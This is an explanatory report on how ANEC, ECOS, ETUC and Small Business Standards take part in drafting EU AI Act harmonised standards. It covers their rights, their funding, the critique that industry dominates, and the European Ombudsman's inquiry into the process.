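# Annex III organisations in European AI standardisation: ANEC, ECOS, ETUC and Small Business Standards

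## The four organisations and their rights in European standard-setting

Annex III organisations are four European associations that can receive EU money to take part in writing technical standards. ANEC represents consumers, ECOS represents environmental interests, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) represents workers, and Small Business Standards (SBS) represents small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). The name comes from Annex III of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012 on European standardisation* (2012), which governs how the EU institutions deal with the bodies that write European standards. The regulation is still in force, although the Commission proposed a replacement on 6 October 2026. Representatives of the four associations sit in drafting committees, where they propose wording and object to other people's wording but do not vote.

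For years, the four organisations' rights in standard-setting mattered mainly to people interested in standards for products such as hairdressers' gloves and emergency-stop buttons. They became relevant to AI policy in 2024, when the EU adopted the AI Act and left much of the technical detail to standards.

### What the AI Act leaves to standards

The AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to manage risks, keep logs, control the quality of their data and allow for human oversight, among other duties. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples of such systems. Articles 9 to 15 of the Act state the duties in general terms, so the Commission asked standards bodies to supply the detail. Its current request, the *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), covers ten topics and asks, where applicable,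 for testing procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria".

The documents it asks for are mostly harmonised standards, which are European standards that a standards organisation writes at the Commission's request to support an EU law. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the Official Journal, a company that follows the standard gains a presumption of conformity. For example, if the Official Journal cited a standard on human oversight and a maker of CV-sorting software followed it, a national authority would have to start by assuming that the software met the oversight requirements the standard covers.

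Harmonised standards are voluntary. A company can show compliance another way, but it must then work out for itself what the law requires and persuade the authority that its reading is correct. Most firms prefer to use the standard, so whoever writes it has considerable influence over what the law means in practice.

The standards for the AI Act are written by CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. In 2021 they set up a joint committee, JTC 21, to draft the AI standards. Danish Standards runs its secretariat. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), a joint committee consists of one common delegation per country, normally with no more than three delegates at a meeting, and each delegation should present a national view that takes account of all the interests affected.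 Working groups of individual experts, one level below the committee, do the drafting.

According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, CEN and CENELEC missed two deadlines for the standards. The Commission's first request, made in May 2023, set a deadline of April 2025. Its new request of June 2025 gave them about ten more weeks, until the end of August. In 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the high-risk duties, partly because the standards did not exist. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate. By October 2026 one harmonised standard had been published.

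The AI Act's list of high-risk uses is also called Annex III, but it has no connection with the four organisations. They are called "Annex III organisations" because of an annex to the standardisation regulation, while an "Annex III system" is one covered by the AI Act's list, such as recruitment software.

### Who the four speak for

CEN and CENELEC work by national delegation. Consumers, unions and companies are supposed to bring their views to the standards body in their own country, which balances them and presents a single position at European level. A consumer group without a seat on the national committee therefore has no influence on the national vote. *Annex III organizations*, published by KAN, a German body that represents workplace safety in standardisation, links the Annex III category to this weakness, citing the Commission's 2009 observation that certain groups had weak or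 fragmented representation in many member states. CEN's own *Effective participation of Annex III Organizations in Standardization* describes the national expertise needed to represent these groups as "often weak or absent".

ANEC (Association Normalisation Européenne pour les Consommateurs) represents consumers and draws its mandate from national consumer organisations. It worked on the first AI Act standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). ECOS, the Environmental Coalition on Standards, represents environmental groups. Both organisations specialise in standards.

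ETUC is a trade union confederation for which standardisation is a secondary activity. According to its presentation in CEN-CENELEC's *Annex III Organizations* (2026), a set of slides for committee officers, its secretariat has about 55 staff, with the equivalent of 3.6 full-time posts overseeing standardisation. Another 14 to 17 experts take part in technical committees. Delegates from member unions meet twice a year to set the political direction, and task forces follow particular fields, including AI. ETUC joins a committee only if the project directly affects workers and ETUC has a competent person to send and the resources to keep them there for several years.

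Unlike the other three organisations, SBS represents businesses. *Four reasons why societal stakeholders and SMEs make EU standards stronger*, a leaflet that ECOS produced for all four organisations, gives their number as 22 million SMEs. SBS pays experts from small firms to join the drafting. People often describe the four together as civil society, but the label fits SBS loosely at best. A small company selling AI software has an obvious interest in a standard that is short and cheap to follow, and ANEC or ETUC may want a different one. The four have good reason to take the same side on other questions, such as whether large firms dominate the drafting.

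CEN and CENELEC long treated SBS separately too. In November 2016 their boards agreed to let the "societal" organisations (ANEC, ECOS and ETUC) file formal Opinions on draft standards from January 2017. SBS gained the same right only on 2 September 2024. CENELEC's page on the procedure still names only the three societal organisations.

### Eligibility, money and the duty to include

Annex III does not name the four organisations. It sets criteria for one organisation in each category, and any organisation that meets them can apply. The organisation must be non-governmental and non-profit, its statutes must commit it to representing its group in European standardisation, and it must hold a mandate from national non-profit organisations in at least two thirds of the member states, currently 18 of 27. The consumer, environmental and social organisations must also be independent of industry,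 commercial and other conflicting interests. The SME criteria do not include this test, which would be hard to apply to an organisation that represents businesses.

Under Article 16, the EU may fund these organisations' running costs, legal and technical expertise, participation in technical work and promotion of standards. It awards the money as grants after a call for proposals, so none of the four is entitled to it. The Commission may adjust the criteria on non-profit status and representativeness by itself, but adding or removing a category of organisation would require new legislation.

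The four organisations' claim to participate rests on Article 5. It requires CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, the telecommunications standards organisation, to "encourage and facilitate" appropriate representation and effective participation of all relevant stakeholders, in particular through the EU-funded organisations. The duty covers the proposal and acceptance of new projects, technical discussion, comments on drafts, the revision of existing standards and publicity for finished ones, but Article 5 does not list adoption. As KAN points out, the regulation grants no voting rights, and the standards organisations decide what form participation takes.

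On paper, Article 17 backs this duty with a financial incentive. When the EU gives standards organisations grants to develop standards, payment is normally conditional on SMEs, consumers, and environmental and social stakeholders being appropriately represented and able to participate.

In 2022 the European Parliament and Council amended the regulation so that only representatives of the national standards bodies may decide whether to accept a Commission request, whether to start the projects needed to fulfil it, and whether to adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standards. The change has applied since 9 July 2023, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The new EU Reg 2022/2480* (2023). The Annex III organisations already had no vote in CEN and CENELEC, and the amendment expressly leaves room for "advisory opinions". But because of the amendment, CEN and CENELEC could not now give ANEC a vote on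 an AI Act standard even if their members wanted to.

Under the AI Act, CEN and CENELEC are also to seek to "enhance multi-stakeholder governance ensuring a balanced representation of interests", along with the effective participation of all relevant stakeholders, as the European Commission restates Article 40 in its 2025 request. This comes at the end of a list that also includes investment, innovation, competitiveness and global cooperation. Article 40 contains no measure of balance, such as a quota or a minimum share of seats. The request adds that CEN and CENELEC must report to the Commission every three months on how they have facilitated the participation of small firms and societal stakeholders.

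### One standard from request to citation

EN 18286, on quality management systems for AI providers, is the only AI Act standard to have completed the whole standard-setting process. It shows fairly well where in that process an Annex III organisation can act and where it can only observe.

Before issuing a standardisation request, the Commission must consult the EU-funded stakeholder organisations, and it recorded having done so in 2025. The organisations can also join the ad hoc group in which CEN and CENELEC gather comments on a draft request (CEN-CENELEC, *From policy to practice*, 2026). The two Technical Boards, where each national member has one delegate, then decide whether to accept the request. The four organisations may send an observer there, submit papers and advise on priorities.

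The four organisations cannot attend the Technical Boards' members-only sessions. ETUC (2024) reported their concern that CEN and CENELEC would write these sessions into the rules and allow decisions to be made in them. The January 2026 rules provide for members-only sessions and leave the agenda to the chair.

A new project needs a vote of the national members, and at least five of them must be willing to work on it. An Annex III organisation may suggest a project or offer a text as a starting point. JTC 21's Working Group 2, which DIN (2026) lists as the responsible European group, drafted EN 18286. The four organisations have the most to gain at the drafting stage, because each has an observer in the full committee but an expert in the working group, who can propose and contest wording with the "same rights as all other experts", according to the CEN-CENELEC slides. They do not need to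 ask each committee for permission to take part. CEN-CENELEC's *The concept of Cooperation with European Organizations and other stakeholders* (2021) cites decisions of both Technical Boards that open every technical committee and its relevant working groups to them without restriction.

Automatic entry applies only in Europe. ETUC notes that ISO, the international standards organisation, has no equivalent. This matters because CEN and CENELEC may base AI Act standards on ISO texts that are compatible with the Act.

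When the draft is ready, the committee chair judges whether there is consensus. If there is doubt, the national members can decide by majority, but the committee must record any sustained opposition, including opposition from a participating partner organisation (the formal status the four hold in CEN and CENELEC). ANEC can therefore have its objection recorded but cannot block the draft.

The draft next goes to the national standards bodies for public enquiry, which consists of twelve weeks of comment and a first vote. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), a draft of EN 18286, dates from October 2025. National groups can comment through their own standards body, and in Germany DIN's mirror committee for JTC 21 handles the text. Annex III organisations can also comment directly, and JTC 21 must decide what to do about each comment.

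At this point they can also submit an Opinion, a short form separate from any comments, in which the organisation says whether it is favourable or not favourable to the draft. Every voter can see the Opinion while the ballot is open, and it appears alongside the results afterwards. CEN says it "does not affect the outcome of the vote". The committee must consider it but decides on the follow-up. ETUC told committee officers in January 2026 that it rarely used this right, which it called "nice to have" but with "limited teeth".

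In the **formal vote**, the national members then have eight weeks to approve or reject the final text. For EN 18286 this vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *EN 18286* (2026). The organisations may again comment and submit an Opinion, but the wording can hardly change at this stage, and technical comments are held until the next revision. An unfavourable Opinion can affect the result only by persuading national members to vote no.

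An Annex III organisation that wants national votes has to win them by the enquiry. Under the guidance in CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote*, a national body that voted yes at the enquiry should vote no at the formal vote only if the draft has changed substantially or if the consultant who assesses drafts against the EU law has given a negative verdict. The guidance does not include an unfavourable Opinion from a consumer organisation among these reasons.

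The organisations may appeal to the Technical Board, but only over work in committees to which they have contributed. An appeal is their only procedural way to delay a standard, because the Board does not note the standard's approval while the appeal is pending.

**Citation.** The Commission and the standards organisations check the finished standard against the request, and the Commission publishes the reference if it is satisfied. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), EN 18286 was adopted on 12 July 2026 and took legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal. The four organisations have no formal part in this decision. They can write to the Commission if they think a standard falls short of the law, but only a member state or the European Parliament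 can lodge a formal objection.

### How the votes add up

CEN and CENELEC use different voting thresholds, and a JTC 21 draft follows the rules of whichever organisation leads that project. CEN requires at least 55% of the members that vote to be in favour, and their countries must hold at least 65% of the population of all the countries that voted. CENELEC requires a simple majority of votes plus 71% of weighted votes, with weights ranging from 3 for Malta and Iceland to 29 for the largest countries. Neither organisation counts abstentions.

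When the Commission has requested the standard, votes are counted once for all 34 members and once for only the 29 from the European Economic Area (the EU states plus Norway and Iceland), which leaves out Türkiye, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Serbia and North Macedonia. Under CEN's *Voting policy*, a yes in the EEA count is enough for adoption, whatever the result among all members. If the full count is a yes but the EEA count is a no, the committee and then the Technical Board try to reach agreement. If they fail, the 29 EEA members decide by weighted vote.

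If all 29 national bodies in the count take part in a CEN ballot, at least 16 must vote yes, and their countries must hold at least 65% of a combined population of about 456 million. On the 2026 population figures, Germany and France together have 33.3%, just too little to block a draft. With Austria they have 35.3%, which is enough to block it in that count. Unfavourable Opinions from ANEC, ECOS, ETUC and SBS would not change the count, even if all four gave one. To stop the draft, they would have to persuade the German, French and Austrian national bodies to vote against it, working through national committees where they may have few allies. ETUC told the committee officers that it can vote only through the national bodies and does not have 34 experts to send to them.

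## The case that industry outmatches them

ETUC's lack of experts to send to 34 national bodies is one example of a wider complaint. Companies that sell AI have the staff, money and experience to shape the standards that will regulate them. Most groups that represent consumers, workers and others have much less of all three. Critics argue that a right to speak in the working group gives these groups little influence when companies have more people there, have more time and often write the first draft.

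The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, raised these concerns early in *Inclusive AI governance* (2023), published while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. It interviewed members of JTC 21's working groups and people from civil society organisations. Most of the experts described prohibitive barriers to civil society participation, including the time it takes, the opacity and complexity of the process, and the dominance of industry voices. The institute called its research inconclusive because it had few interviewees.

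A year later, ANEC and BEUC, the European Consumer Organisation, wrote more bluntly in *For a ‘Standardisation Governance Act’* (2024) that civil society's participation was "marginal, and its views are often disregarded". They also argued that giving an organisation access to a committee is different from enabling it to participate effectively.

Karen Yeung, a professor of law, ethics and informatics, and Patricia Shaw, who runs a consultancy, have a narrower objection. They accept that the system works well for making products compatible and setting minimum levels of health and safety, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. But they argue that for AI it offers too little public scrutiny, accountability and opportunity to take part, so well-resourced companies can steer standards towards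 their commercial interests and weaken people's protection.

### Counting the committee

The main attempt to measure the imbalance is *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of participants, so the group searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21". It added people whom other users' posts clearly described as involved, and found a few more through conference profiles and similar pages.

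This produced a list of 143 people. Of these, 54 worked for companies, 24 for consultancies, 23 in academia or think tanks and 13 for civil society, and the other 29 fell outside those groups. Companies and consultancies together made up 55% of the list, and civil society 9%.

The list is incomplete, as Corporate Europe Observatory acknowledges. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) puts the number of registered experts at more than 200. Suppose the total was exactly 200 and included all 143 on the list. Civil society's share was then between 6.5% (13 experts), if none of the other 57 came from civil society, and 35% (70 experts), if all of them did. The share from companies and consultancies was likewise between 39% and 67.5%, so the count does not prove by itself that they were a majority.

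The top of the civil society range is very unlikely. To reach even a quarter of the committee, civil society would need 37 of the 57 people Corporate Europe Observatory did not find, but it had only 13 of the 143 the group did find. The group saw no reason to expect a bias in who reports their membership online, but there may be one, since consultants sell their knowledge of standards and have more reason than a trade union official to advertise their membership.

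There is better data for Working Group 4, one part of JTC 21. Gornet, who had joined the group through AFNOR, used its membership list in her doctoral thesis at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (2025). Of the 218 registered members, 12 (5.5%) came from partner organisations such as those representing consumers and workers, though other civil society experts may have joined through national bodies. Gornet classes three in four members as private, but her definition covers everyone outside government and academia, including ANEC and ETUC. The share from multinationals, almost a third, is more useful.

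The Commission conceded in January 2025 that industry was in the majority, but it had no official figures. It has since cited a committee questionnaire in which experts from outside industry made up more than half.

Industry's share depends heavily on whether consultants are counted as part of it. Companies alone accounted for 38% of the people Corporate Europe Observatory found, and consultants are not always on industry's side, as Shaw's criticism shows. Industry is also much broader than Big Tech. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms. Nearly a quarter worked for American ones, about 13 people, which is the same number as civil society had.

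National committees matter more for the final vote, and some of them publish their members. Kroet reports in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* that the corporate share is 56% in France, 50% in the United Kingdom and 58% in the Netherlands. Corporate Europe Observatory found that civil society had 4% of the French committee and two of the 89 members of the British one. These figures are the strongest numerical evidence for the critique. ANEC might win an argument in a European working group but have hardly anyone to defend the result when AFNOR decides how to vote.

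None of these figures shows who writes the standards. One of Gornet's interviewees estimated that about fifteen people were really active across all of JTC 21's working groups. An officer on a national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that at most five people there wrote standards. Both spoke anonymously. If they are roughly right, two or three well-prepared people from ANEC, ETUC or Microsoft could have a real influence on the standards.

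### How companies gain influence

Most accounts of what happens inside the committee come from two sets of interviews. Corporate Europe Observatory spoke to more than ten people, some of whom agreed to be named. Gornet and Hélène Herman interviewed 16 experts from JTC 21 in 2024, all of them anonymous. *A peek into European standards making for AI* (Gornet and Herman, 2024) reports on the same study, so the two publications are not independent evidence.

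A multinational with branches in several EU countries can join the national standards body in each. Its employees then sit on several national committees, and some represent different countries as experts in JTC 21. By the time a proposal reaches the European committee, the company may already have argued its case in several national ones. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for BEUC, and Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties both described this on the record. Dornier recalled an expert defending a comment by another country's expert, who worked for the same company.

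An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about people from seven countries who raised their hands and voiced very similar opinions, but "they all have the same line manager". One of Gornet's interviewees described presenting a proposal and seeing seven people from seven countries object within ten seconds, all from the same team at one company. The accounts are so alike that they may come from the same witness, so it is safer to treat them as one incident. Two more of Gornet's interviewees reported similar behaviour.

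**Undisclosed clients.** A company can also pay a consultant to take part, including in a country where it has no office. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, participants in JTC 21 meetings are identified only by name and country, and consultants do not have to declare publicly whose interests they represent. The European Commission has confirmed that the committee's online platform does not show experts' professional affiliations. The lack of disclosure is well documented, but the evidence that companies exploit it comes from anonymous sources. These include, unexpectedly, an interviewee whom Gornet counts among the Big Tech experts, who complained that nobody knows whom the consultants work for.

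A working group often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy on testing for bias, for example, can submit it, and the other experts then comment on the company's text. The closer the final standard is to that policy, the less the company has to change. "Those who already have a policy can set the frame," Shrishak said on the record. Gornet's interviewees gave similar accounts anonymously. One, who runs a small firm, described promoting definitions that suited their own product. Small firms can therefore do this too, but large companies have more policies to submit and more people to defend them.

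JTC 21 works by consensus, which gives power to anyone who has the time to keep objecting. One of Gornet's interviewees said that experts can block a standard by spending three hours on a paragraph and returning to the same sentence until the others give up. Another said it had taken two years to write two paragraphs of the proposal for a standard on trustworthy AI. All of this testimony is anonymous, and a long argument about wording doesn't prove bad faith. Long-standing industry experts told Gornet that the procedures keep the system running smoothly and that the trouble comes from people who ignore those procedures.

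ISO and its sister organisation IEC, which the four organisations cannot join automatically, have been developing AI standards since 2018. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*, warn that adopting these texts in JTC 21 may further dilute the representation of weaker European participants. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, more than a third of the standards under development in JTC 21 closely resembled ISO/IEC ones. It found a named editor for seven of the ISO/IEC standards, and six of those editors represented corporations.

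The clearest case is ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on managing AI within an organisation. A Microsoft employee had edited it. An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that Big Tech pushed hard for JTC 21 to use it as the AI Act's standard on quality management. Corporate Europe Observatory itself reports that the dispute delayed the work by more than a year. The Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable because it deals with risks to the organisation, whereas the Act is concerned with risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 instead, so any push by Big Tech for the international text failed, though the delay still did harm.

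Critics say that companies use this influence to keep standards vague. Sebastian Hallensleben, then JTC 21's chair, told Corporate Europe Observatory that many stakeholders preferred "best practice" to "enforceable requirements". But Gornet found that some civil society experts also wanted standards to stay general, because they thought the best way to protect fundamental rights was to require companies to be more transparent. The strongest demand for technical detail came from computer scientists, mostly academics.

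### Money and time

The Commission gave the European Ombudsman yearly averages for its grants to the four organisations. The grants cover all their work on standards, not just AI.

| Organisation | Average EU grant per year | Work on AI standards |
|---|---|---|
| ANEC | €1.37 million | Experts in all JTC 21 working groups |
| ECOS | €833,000 | Follows the work but seems to take no active part in technical discussions |
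| ETUC | €366,000 | Active in several working groups; chairs the task group on inclusiveness |
| SBS | €1.65 million | Convenes Working Group 2 |

The total is about €4.2 million a year. According to the Commission, EU funding covers most of what the organisations spend on taking part. But even an organisation whose grant covers all its spending may have far fewer experts than a multinational can send.

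ETUC has the smallest grant, and its 3.6 full-time posts have to cover every field it works in. One of Gornet's interviewees spent 300 hours a year on a single working group. At that rate, following all five of JTC 21's working groups would take 1,500 hours a year, close to a full-time job. Natalia Giorgi, who works on standardisation at ETUC, told Corporate Europe Observatory that consolidating feedback while taking an active part in meetings was a full-time job. Another of Gornet's interviewees said that an expert who also follows the international work can have up to 11 hours of meetings a week.

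JTC 21 also holds a plenary in person every few months, and experts typically pay for their own transport and hotels. The November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen lasted four days and had about 200 registered participants. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) lists ANEC, ETUC and SBS among those present. Newcomers also need time to learn how the system works. An anonymous expert from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months just to get access to the documents.

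Private foundations have paid for some of ANEC's AI work. The Mercator Foundation financed a project that ANEC ran with BEUC from 2022 to 2024. In 2025 ANEC used a grant from the European AI & Society Fund to set up a task force of nine consumer experts from eight countries, who received training and then followed the work of JTC 21. ANEC also obtained money to train civil society groups and produce a checklist for judging draft standards against fundamental rights.

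Foundations usually fund projects for a limited period, but one of Gornet's interviewees said an expert needs to commit to standardisation for at least three years. ANEC could therefore lose part of its AI capacity partway through work on a standard if a foundation changed its priorities. That capacity would be hard to replace because few consumer groups have AI specialists on staff. ANEC tells organisations that want to get involved that they will often need to contract one.

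### Small firms have a different complaint

Small companies share some of these problems, especially the shortage of time and money. But they will also have to comply with the standards, and they want different things from them.

An expert from a small firm told Gornet that "there is industry and industry," and thought that large companies drowned out smaller ones, which generally prefer specific instructions. A standard that requires a company to set its own targets and document how it meets them suits a multinational with a compliance department, but a ten-person company may have nobody to do this work. Another small-firm expert complained that Big Tech companies, which sell across many sectors, do not listen to firms that work in only one.

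Delay also hurts small firms more than large ones. Without a harmonised standard, a large company can pay lawyers and engineers to show compliance another way, but a small one may not be able to afford this. Small firms therefore have a reason to want standards quickly, even imperfect ones, while consumer groups and unions may prefer to wait for a stricter text.

All of this testimony is anonymous, and small firms disagree about how weak they are. The interviewee who spent 300 hours a year on one working group runs a small company and said that the balance of power with the big groups changed once people saw who was writing the standard. This person thinks even the smallest participants can have a say if they put in the time.

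### No category for fundamental rights

The AI Act's high-risk uses include systems for law enforcement, border control and the courts. The four Annex III categories cover consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment, but not an asylum seeker being assessed by such a system. Lawmakers set these categories in 2012. Giorgi told Corporate Europe Observatory that, until the AI Act, harmonised standards had mainly supported health and safety requirements.

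ANEC and ETUC raise questions of rights, but their mandates are to represent consumers and workers. Organisations such as Equinet, a network of equality bodies, and 5Rights, which works on children's rights, also take part in JTC 21, but without Annex III status or the funding and automatic access that come with it.

Their expertise matters because the Act leaves difficult questions open. ANEC and BEUC pointed out that the Commission's proposal required providers to examine their data for possible biases but did not define bias. If CV-sorting software shortlists 20% of male applicants and 16% of equally qualified women, somebody has to decide whether that gap is acceptable, and that takes more than knowing how to build the software.

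One response, which the Ada Lovelace Institute suggested in 2023, is to add a category to Annex III. But the institute doubted that more participation by civil society would provide the legal and political guidance the standards needed. ANEC and BEUC went further and argued that harmonised standards should not define or interpret fundamental rights. Giorgi asked how anyone could technically translate human rights into standards.

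If that objection is right, it would still apply to a committee in which civil society held 35% of the places, or even half. But if these questions are kept out of standards, a court or parliament will not necessarily answer them first. As the Ada Lovelace Institute noted, when there is no standard, individual companies generally decide, and ANEC and ETUC have no seat there.

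## The case that the process is already inclusive, and the Ombudsman's inquiry

The European Commission and the standards organisations argue that companies have to take part because they know how AI systems work, that society is better represented in JTC 21 than in comparable committees, and that public officials check whatever the committee produces. The Commission has made this case in two written replies that don't entirely agree. The first, in January 2025, answered questions from Corporate Europe Observatory. The second, in February 2026, was much longer and went to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints of maladministration by EU institutions.

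### Why the Commission accepts so much industry

In January 2025 the European Commission conceded that industry was in the majority and called this "a functional feature" of standards, which are highly technical and need industry's input. In 2026 it added that companies are the main users of harmonised standards, so it is reasonable for them to take an active part in writing them.

The point about knowledge is valid but limited. A logging requirement protects no one if engineers cannot build it into a working product, and the engineers who make such products are the people most likely to notice the problem. This justifies having plenty of engineers on the committee, but they need not all work for the companies that the standard will regulate, since academic computer scientists also know how AI systems work.

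The point about users supports both sides. A company that makes CV-sorting software will use the standard and will benefit if it is easy to meet, but applicants rejected by the software have to live with the result without ever using the standard.

The Commission also said that experts from societal organisations, especially experts in law and fundamental rights, were "clearly more numerous" in JTC 21 than in committees working on other safety rules. It named ANEC, ETUC, 5Rights, Equinet and Algorithm Audit. It gave no numbers, but the claim is plausible. However, the comparison is a poor test of inclusiveness, because a committee whose work bears on fundamental rights should have more rights experts than one working on emergency-stop buttons.

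The defence also rests on funding. Besides its grants to the four organisations, the European Commission has supported StandICT.eu, an initiative that funds experts who need help to take part, and has paid to recruit experts from societal organisations, academia and small firms. In its 2026 reply, the Commission said that EU funding for the four organisations and their participation in technical groups had both grown between 2015 and 2023. It also conceded, much as critics argue, that the four still struggle with long procedures, the cost of taking part, the way standards bodies run themselves, and a lack of skills.

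### The inclusiveness task group and its questionnaire

JTC 21 has had a task group on inclusiveness since January 2023, when SBS and ETUC proposed one. An ETUC representative has chaired it from the start, and one from ANEC later became co-chair. The group meets every month, and SBS, some civil society organisations, a few industry representatives and Commission officials take part.

On 14 March 2025 the group sent out a questionnaire on the nationality, gender and interests of the experts in JTC 21's working groups. According to the Commission, the answers show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together make up more than half of the experts.

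This is hard to reconcile with what the Commission had said a year earlier, and the Commission did not explain the difference. The difference may come from the word "independents". Of the 143 people on Corporate Europe Observatory's list, 45% worked for neither companies nor consultancies. If seven of the 24 consultants on that list called themselves independent, the figure would rise above half. The two counts may therefore describe much the same committee, and the disagreement may be about whether a consultant with undisclosed clients is independent.

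The Commission gave the Ombudsman no response rate and no separate figure for civil society. The results and the measures the task group proposed in response are on CEN-CENELEC's online platform, which requires a login, so outsiders can't check the figure most favourable to the process. Even if that figure is right, a majority made up largely of academics and civil servants would be weak evidence of how well consumers and workers are represented.

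### What CEN and CENELEC say for themselves

In an annex to the Commission's reply, CEN and CENELEC said they had made significant efforts to inform the public about the AI standards, "beyond what was customary". They listed a website for JTC 21, a LinkedIn group, a page on their own site and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers.

ETUC, which has the smallest EU grant of the four organisations, coordinates that newsletter and so does part of the work that CEN and CENELEC cite as evidence of their openness. However, in the November 2025 issue, ETUC had to tell readers that all ongoing projects were confidential and that they should contact their national standards body for details.

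Access to European standardisation is mostly through the national standards bodies. Anyone with an interest can ask to join through one, and the Commission noted in January 2025 that those who join can see the minutes and the list of members. National delegations and the search for consensus also prevent any single company from outvoting everyone else. But these arrangements make the process inclusive only if the national committees are themselves balanced, and civil society makes up 4% of the French committee.

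National bodies also host the committee's plenaries. Corporate Europe Observatory asked whether holding the February 2024 plenary in Microsoft's Dublin office was a conflict of interest. The Commission answered that the Irish standards body could choose its own venue, and that the next plenary took place at the university in Bath. This answer seems reasonable, and the issue fairly minor.

### Checks by public authorities

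The Commission's strongest argument, which relies on four checks, may be that the committee does not make the final decision. Only a check that takes effect during drafting could bring missing groups into the discussion, because by the end anyone involved can only accept or reject the text.

CEN and CENELEC must report to the Commission every year on how they apply the standardisation regulation, including its duty to involve stakeholders. CEN gathered much of the data for its 2025 report through an online survey of its own members, the national standards bodies. Both organisations report more often on participation in the AI standards. The Commission told the Ombudsman that they do so every six months, although its 2025 request sets an interval of three months.

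This is the only one of the four checks aimed at who takes part, and it comes early enough to make a difference. Reporting may reveal an imbalance, but the Commission described no consequence for a poor report. It did not mention the condition that Article 17 of the standardisation regulation attaches to grants, which could supply a consequence. Nearly three years after its first request, the Commission still had no official figures on who sits in JTC 21.

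Commission officials also attend the meetings. Seven are registered as observers in JTC 21, and five of those come from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act's implementation. They explain the law to the experts and try to catch problems that would later stop the Commission from citing a standard, but they do not vote or draft.

The presence of Commission officials during drafting can partly make up for an imbalance among the experts, but only when the objection is a legal one. Suppose an ANEC expert objects that a clause falls short of the AI Act, and ten company experts disagree. If an official sides with ANEC, the numbers matter much less, because everyone in the room knows that the Commission can refuse to cite the standard.

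The third check is the Commission's assessment of the finished standard. For the AI Act, it uses its own staff instead of outside consultants. In February 2025, about a dozen officials tested the assessment on all the drafts and found problems with the level of technical detail, the structure and scope of the standards, and how they fitted together. They used a checklist that will also guide the final assessment. Its criteria include coherence with EU law, enough clarity to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and reproducible tests. None of the criteria the Commission described concerns who took part in the drafting.

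This looks like a serious review, and the Commission's rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 suggests that it is willing to turn standards down. However, the Commission says it has no power to interfere with the technical content of a standard that meets the legal requirements. If JTC 21 could require providers to test for bias either every month or every year, and both would satisfy the Act, the Commission would have to accept whichever the committee chose. The balance of interests in the working group matters most for this kind of choice, which the assessment can't correct.

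Finally, the European Parliament or a member state can object to a standard that the Commission has cited. The Commission then decides whether to keep the reference, restrict it or withdraw it. This check applies only to the finished standard, and the Commission is reviewing a standard it has already approved.

If a standard fails, the Commission can adopt common specifications, technical requirements it sets itself. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so for the AI Act. It said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate, and might issue guidance to cover the delay.

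### The complaint and the two rulings behind it

Corporate Europe Observatory was not satisfied with the answers it had received in January 2025. In May it sent the Commission a legal paper it had commissioned from an outside lawyer. It also requested the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2. On 16 July, having received no reply to that request, it complained to the Ombudsman. The Commission replied on 28 August that it did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing the experts' affiliations.

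The group wanted the Commission to publish those affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, have minutes and working documents made public, and improve the balance of interests. It modelled these demands on the Commission's rules for its own expert groups, which advise it on policy. The European Ombudsman recorded in a separate inquiry that, under those rules, agendas and minutes should be available in a public register.

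The legal argument rests on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court said that the Commission subjects the standards organisations' work to "detailed monitoring" and checks the final drafts before publication. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it held that harmonised standards "form part of EU law" and that an overriding public interest justified disclosing the standards requested in that case. Corporate Europe Observatory reasoned that if standards are law, the people who write them should work as openly as other lawmakers.

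The conclusion, though attractive, goes further than the judgments. The 2024 case was about access to finished standards. The principle that people must be able to read the law that binds them does not by itself entitle them to read the minutes of every meeting where it was drafted.

### Thirteen questions and the Commission's reply

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened her inquiry, case 1974/2025/MIK, on 26 September 2025. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked the Commission thirteen questions about its monitoring and about the transparency and inclusiveness of the process. She wrote that CEN and CENELEC would have to make not only technical choices but also "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights. She also asked to inspect documents, including a list of JTC 21's members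 and their affiliations.

One of Anjinho's questions was about the Commission's statement, in its January 2025 answer, that it was "not responsible for the content" that the standards organisations produce "or the way in which they produce it". She thought this was hard to reconcile with recent case law.

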